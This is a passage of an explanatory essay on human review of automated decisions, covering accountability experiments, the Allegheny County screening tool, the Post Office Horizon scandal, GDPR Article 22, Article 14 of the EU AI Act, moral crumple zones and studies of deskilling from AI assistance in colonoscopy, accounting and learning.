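Even people who are right to override a system may suffer for it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, but his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the incident, and he received no reward. People remember Petrov because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how often an officer in his position would be right.

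### How sure an officer has to be

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the asymmetry can matter. Let q be the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation costs the officer F in blame, overriding a right one costs O, and writing the justification costs j either way. Overriding is the cheaper choice for the officer when

q × F > (1 − q) × O + j

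which is the same as q > (O + j) ÷ (F + O).

If F is $100, O is $400 and j is $25, the officer has to be more than 85% sure that the software is wrong to gain by objecting. At the earlier costs of $5,000 for paying an invalid claim and $500 for stopping a valid one, the insurer should want the officer to object whenever q is above about 10%, even after paying $25 for the justification. When q is between 10% and 85%, the officer has a personal reason to pay claims that the insurer would want stopped.

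The asymmetry also discourages officers from looking at the evidence. If nothing in a typical file could make them 85% sure, reading it will not change what they do.

Requiring reasons for an override can still be sensible. When a system is usually right, many overrides are mistakes, and having to write down a reason may stop an officer from acting on a hunch. The problem comes from requiring reasons for overrides but not approvals. An employer that also asked for reasons in a random sample of approvals would make following the software less of a safe choice.

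### Making people answer for their decisions

Employers often hope that accountability will make staff more careful. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, defines accountability as a person's obligation to explain and justify a decision, and responsibility as the duty to get a task done. People may feel less responsible for a task when they share it with other people or with software.

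In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affected students using an automated aid in a flight simulator. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors. An insurer that questions officers about how many files they close is therefore unlikely to get more careful decisions.

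Making professional pilots accountable for how they used automation had no significant effect in the experiment reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives every day, so an experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight may add little. The pilots who said they felt more accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which describes the pilot experiment less fully, reports the same pattern among students. This pattern doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable without either causing the other.

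In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. This fits the idea that accountable students stopped following the less reliable aid blindly, though the task was simple and the sample was small.

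### Thinking harder or defending oneself

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has long studied why accountability helps only in some cases. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant. The researchers described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description.

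Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before they stated a position, and half did so afterwards. Trained coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant a one-sided view, such as calling the death penalty barbaric and leaving it there. A score of 3 meant seeing at least two sides without connecting them. The averages were:

| Expected to justify their views to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
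|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener wanted to hear. They seem to have prepared by imagining objections. Once they had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, as they looked for reasons they were right.

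Participants who knew their listener's views tended to move towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, those who wrote down their thoughts before stating their position averaged 5.49 if they expected to meet a liberal, 4.37 if they expected a conservative, and 4.80 if they expected nobody. Those who stated their position first did not shift significantly.

The gains were modest, since even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7. Complex thoughts are also not necessarily more accurate. Because everyone learned who their listener was before taking a position, those who wrote after taking one may have considered both sides earlier and written only their defence.

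The results still suggest why a common software design works badly. Suppose an officer presses "pay" and a box then asks for the reason. The officer has already committed to an answer and will probably write whatever supports it. The officer may also know that the manager likes high agreement with the software. Asking for the reason before the decision, and having it read by a reviewer whose preferences the officer does not know, would come closer to the condition that made people think.

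In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps also requires an audience that people respect and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Few offices are likely to meet all these conditions, because managers usually make their preferences known and staff have past decisions to defend.

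### Judging the method or the result

An employer must also choose whether to judge how people reached a decision or how it turned out. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, discusses this choice for intelligence analysts. Judging results can be unfair when luck plays a large part, and it encourages manipulation. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to make growth look steady. Judging the method avoids some of this, but it can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous. It can also hurt dissenters, whose colleagues may accuse them of not following the proper process.

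In an office with decision software, following the recommendation can easily become the proper procedure, so a claims officer who overrides it has broken procedure even if the override turns out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that rewarding accurate results could compensate dissenters for the damage to their careers. In a later forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people judged on accuracy made better forecasts than people judged on method, though those judged on method shared knowledge more effectively. Forecasters, unlike claims officers, find out fairly soon whether they were right.

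Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability can change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Analysts who fear blame for missing a nuclear weapons programme will raise more false alarms, even if they are no better at telling real programmes from innocent ones. Similarly, officers who are punished for bad overrides will make fewer good ones too.

### Responsibility without influence

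Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what they were doing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites similar conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (so they must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job well. Supplying these conditions takes an employer more work than assigning someone responsibility.

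Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating. Afterwards, one of their main requests was a clear account of their role and responsibilities.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer, who wanted to assess the comments before changing the assistant, used them to update it only once. The tutors liked a redesigned screen that let them choose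 conversations and share comments with each other, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

Neither study varied how accountable people were, so they can't show whether accountability would have made the reviewers more careful. They do suggest that it might fail because a tutor who expects the assistant to carry on unchanged has little reason to study a conversation closely, even with a manager asking questions. If something then goes wrong, the tutor may get the blame for a system they could not influence. The same problem arises when laws require a human reviewer.

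### Overriding wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode their software even when they needed permission to do so. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

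A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores, for example by leaving out events in a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake, overriding the label in the other 43%.

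Hotline workers were also good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited these families and opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This suggests that the hotline workers had picked out families who needed help.

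A wrong score here means one that differed from the score the model should have produced, and even that intended score may have misjudged the child's risk. Most of the differences were small. Workers could correct the fault's effects without diagnosing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the information behind each score, though workers might also have trusted that information and stopped looking at the original records.

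Several conditions probably made the overrides possible. Workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records themselves, where the family's correct history still appeared. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. They also had discretion, because the county expected them to consider matters the score left out, such as a recent investigation. Declining to investigate was also normal, since the county investigated only about 45% of the reports studied, both before and after it introduced the tool.

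The need for approval did not prevent overrides, but the "mandatory" label probably discouraged them. Workers investigated 71% of cases that truly scored as mandatory, up from 58% of similar cases before the tool. Some of that increase may have come from the score itself. Approval may also have made some overrides easier, because a supervisor who agrees with a worker shares the blame if the decision goes wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate these effects because they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions.

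The workers responded clearly to scores that were too low, but they responded to scores that were too high only in the top range. Fear of blame is one possible explanation, since a needless investigation is easier to defend than a decision to leave a child in danger. Signs of danger may also be easier to recognise in a phone call than signs of safety.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

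Britain's sub-postmasters, who ran local Post Office branches, had much less chance of successfully disputing a computer's output. The Post Office's Horizon software sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it was not. In 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that a sub-postmaster could not record a dispute in Horizon and had to ring a helpline. More than 900 sub-postmasters were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to the Morning Star's *Government to review use of digital evidence in courts*.

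In courts in England and Wales, they faced a legal presumption that the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working. The Law Gazette recounts that Parliament repealed the section, with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it "serves no useful purpose". The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the resulting rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

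A defendant could challenge the presumption in theory, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the evidence of faults. A sub-postmaster could be certain of having taken nothing and still be unable to prove that the software was wrong. The presumption also gave prosecutors and courts less reason to ask how reliable the software was.

When theft is rare, even reliable software could implicate many innocent people. If 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters stole in a year, and the software flagged all 20 but also reported a false shortfall at 0.2% of the honest branches, about half of the people it implicated would be innocent.

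Successive governments have resisted changing the rule because computers produce evidence in nearly every case. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes one former minister's warning of "unnecessary delays" and another's concern about the burden on prosecutors. The concern is reasonable because proving the reliability of every phone and till would take time and rarely change a verdict. But a court could ask for more proof where the computer record is the main evidence that any crime took place, as it often was in the Horizon cases.

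The government asked for views on reform in January 2025, but the presumption was still in force in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Her amendment would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. In March, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He said this would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

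In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the software it used before Horizon, although the government had already agreed to compensate people affected by Capture. The woman convicted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New procedural rules would not solve that problem unless they also gave defendants this access.

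## Laws and policies that require a human reviewer

Many governments let software help with serious decisions only if a person takes part. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 official texts, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

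A ban on solely automated decisions can easily produce a reviewer in name only. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 600 claims a day, and the law requires a person to take part in each refusal. If one officer spending 48 seconds on each claim is enough to comply, the insurer has an obvious reason not to hire a team with time to read the files. It can then truthfully state in its annual report that a person reviews every refusal. Directors and auditors who read this have less reason to ask how often the software is wrong, so the system may get less scrutiny than it would with no reviewer.

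### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

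On a literal reading, Article 22 stops applying as soon as an employee clicks "confirm". European regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". To comply, an organisation needs a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant information. Article 22 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches, but under the guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often.

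How often reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of how well they review its decisions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. A perfect reviewer overturns those 10 and agrees with the software 99% of the time. A reviewer who overturns 10 decisions at random has the same agreement rate, but will probably fix none of the errors and overturn 10 correct decisions.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as the first opportunity for the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22. A person in Germany had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the information behind the score, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the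 law firm Michalsons words it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to turn to, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

After this judgment, a signature on the refusal is not enough to show that a person made the decision. The court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A regulator could estimate a bank's reliance by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off score. If the bank lends to 90% of those just above it and 10% of those just below, the score probably decides most of these cases, because the applicants are otherwise much alike. Article 22 does not require banks to make this comparison.

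The court sent the case back to Germany to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. Article 22 may also change. On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws was still going through the EU's legislative process after disagreement delayed a vote.

### The British test

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. In 2020, Britain's data protection regulator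 had warned, in guidance that Green quotes, that a decision does not escape the rules "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it".

The Act also gives organisations less reason to employ a token reviewer, because it allows them to make most significant decisions without human involvement. An organisation that does so must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

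An insurer can therefore openly automate refusals, but a person may review a claim only if the claimant asks. Green objects to relying on such requests because many people lack the knowledge or means to make one, and the decision has already harmed people by the time they ask. An organisation can comply with the Act either by involving a reviewer meaningfully or by offering these safeguards. The Act does not require it to measure how many wrong decisions either approach corrects.

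### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. Article 26 does not mention time for review, though "support" could include it.

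A supplier might try to meet the requirement about automation bias with a paragraph in the manual and a training session, but such measures have not worked well. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not reduce errors, and training reduced only one kind. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in the simulator either, but the two students in each crew worked side by side, so separate checks may work better.

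Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Technical standards could supply a test, but they are late. The Council of the European Union cites this delay as a reason for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

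National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the postponed uses, so nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet in December 2026. An office that handles burst-pipe claims would probably not have to comply even in 2028, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers life and health insurance but not home insurance.

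### The European Commission's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay.

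The researchers trained software on the results to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen solved more sums or repaid more money. Of them, 460 worked alone, 474 saw the fair software's recommendations and 477 saw the generic software's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

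The professionals relied only a little on the software, and about equally on both versions. Even when the software rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the recommendations still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone favoured women over men. This bias disappeared with the fair software, and with the generic software it became a bias against women. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair software did not reduce bias by nationality.

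EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission website, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this, but it had no group in which the software decided alone. The professionals probably discriminated less than the generic software would have, because they often ignored it. They ignored the fair software just as often, so they don't seem to have been selectively rejecting discriminatory advice.

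The results are another reason to distrust agreement rates. Suppose biased software recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time. They will choose 550 men and 450 women, even though rejecting 45% of the recommendations would not look like rubber-stamping.

Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for doing a job, and real recruiters can ask an applicant questions. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override the software. A legal right to override would not by itself change those priorities or provide that guidance.

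### Requiring evidence that review works

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. Officials decide that an algorithm is too unreliable to act alone, so they add a human reviewer and treat the problem as solved. If the reviewer cannot reliably catch the algorithm's errors, the public is still exposed to them.

Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and courts. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, typically to detain people the algorithms had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

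In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change some, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do so.

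None of the policies in the survey required anyone to test beforehand how well people worked with the algorithm. Green proposes that an agency should have to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the agency's staff can oversee it. Researchers would first test the arrangement on members of the public, then on the professionals who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

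Gaube and colleagues share many of Green's concerns, including that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but they try to make oversight work. They would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In order of increasing difficulty, they say a reviewer may need to take over when the system fails, spot its errors, or achieve better results with the system than either could alone. A law that only requires "human oversight" doesn't specify which of these the reviewer must do.

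Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's wrong scores, which shows that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges this case but gives more weight to the many studies with worse results. The workers had advantages that other reviewers may lack, which is a reason to test each arrangement separately, as Green recommends.

Testing how well reviewers catch errors is difficult when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 ordinary cases contain about ten errors. If a reviewer catches seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Planting extra errors would make the estimate more precise but probably too high, because people find errors more easily when they are common.

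Another defence of human review is that someone who loses a benefit may feel entitled to have a person consider their circumstances, even if software would make fewer mistakes. Green accepts that some decisions call for this kind of individual judgement. But an officer who spends 48 seconds on a file can hardly provide it.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system with a human overseer fails, the overseer is easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed it or chose to use it.

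In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after operators shut off pumps that were supplying it with emergency cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". However, the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble but kept the reactor running.

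Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

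The operators did make mistakes in both accidents, and Elish says the pilots had enough information to recover. How much blame the operators deserved is therefore open to argument, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed too much. Operators also sometimes escape blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard about it.

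In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had apparently been streaming a television show. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

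A legally required reviewer can easily end up in the same position. When an officer confirms 600 refusals a day, each one carries the officer's name, not the names of the managers who bought the software and set the quota.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because a witness picked the matched person out of a photo line-up right after the match.

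## Loss of skill and of the habit of judging

A reviewer with enough time and authority still has to know how to judge the work. Claims officers learn this by handling claims, and they get less practice once software handles most claims. An officer with twenty years' experience might forget how to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe. A new officer who has always had the software might never learn. Another might still know how but no longer try.

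People often call all three losses deskilling, but each needs different evidence. To show that people have forgotten a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using the system. To show that people fail to learn a skill, they can compare beginners who have the system with beginners who don't. Loss of the habit of judging is the hardest to measure, because an officer who can't recognise mould in a photograph and one who doesn't look will both miss it. An insurer could distinguish them by saying that the photograph shows a problem and asking both to find it.

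### How reliance feeds on itself

An officer who relies on the software gets less practice, becomes worse at spotting its errors, and then has more reason to rely on it. This can happen even if the software never improves. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, a $20 check saved $50 on average because it revealed half of the errors. After a few years with little practice, the officer has to look up rules they used to know, so a check costs $40 and reveals only a quarter of the errors. It now saves $25, less than the check costs, so the officer has good reason to stop checking and loses the remaining practice. This calculation doesn't count the skill that officers maintain by checking.

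*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle at an accounting firm in northern Europe. The firm's accountants tracked how clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery lost value. This was laborious because a company's accounts and tax return can show different amounts of depreciation, and the accountants had to keep track of the difference over the years. In about 2008 the firm adopted software that did the calculations and produced finished tax forms.

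The software rarely made a mistake. The tax office asked fewer questions, and accountants could paste in the software's suggested answers to those it did ask. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants seldom read the explanations. One recalled paying little attention in training sessions because the software already took the rules into account. Managers saw the work going faster without problems, so they encouraged training but did not require it, and relied on one employee to keep up with the rules.

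In 2015 the firm moved all its accounting to a single system that could not do this work. The employee who knew the rules soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office asked about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old software had recorded them automatically and some accountants did not know they needed to be recorded. The firm called in consultants from the software's maker and made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

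All three losses seem to have occurred at the firm. An experienced accountant became unsure how to do the work. Two others, who joined around the time the software arrived, never learned the finer points of the work. The accountants also stopped checking forms they were legally responsible for.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody tested their skills. It is also debatable whether the firm was wrong to let the skill fade. Its staff worked faster for seven years, and the trouble began when managers removed the software without realising how much staff depended on it.

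### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

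In the three months before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In about the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which made room for more of the patients the study counted, so the doctors' total workload may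 have grown much less. Detection also fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor used to the AI's markings might search less thoroughly without them. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, that doctors may spend less effort scanning for growths and more on other parts of the examination, such as deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, which fits this explanation, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable fall.

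A Norwegian trial tested whether using AI causes a loss of skill that lasts after doctors stop using it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are hard to reconcile with a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, although the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using it.

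A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, according to the researchers' *Reply to Henry and East*. Their detection rate without AI still did not decline, though they may have been improving for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

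The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI only in the Polish study. In their reply to letters about it, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as meant to generate hypotheses. The study is a reason to run a randomised trial but does not establish that experts forget how to find adenomas.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets an assistant. In medical education, failing to acquire a skill in the first place is called "never-skilling", according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026).

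In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features using Trio, a Python library new to them. One group could consult an AI assistant that would write correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it. The group with the assistant finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

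The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that engineers need to check what an AI writes. People who worked without the assistant had made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how 24 of the engineers used the assistant:

| How engineers used the assistant | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
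|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

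Engineers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more interested to begin with. Everyone took the quiz straight after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would last.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a similar pattern among school students. In their experiment, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, with a tutoring version that gave hints designed with teachers, or with neither. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, count this experiment among the first causal evidence on the subject.

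The ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, students who had practised with it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without any AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the drop in exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, so beginners may not notice the problem themselves.

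Some learners do better with AI. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active classroom. The tutor's designers had made sure that students did the reasoning themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so the difference may reflect who was in each group. But it is plausible that a marking on the screen teaches a beginner what an adenoma looks like, whereas a finished answer to a mathematics problem doesn't teach a student how to solve the next one.

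### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues tested whether people also become less willing to try. Participants solved fraction problems for a fixed payment and could skip any of them. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem suggests that a person did not want to attempt it.

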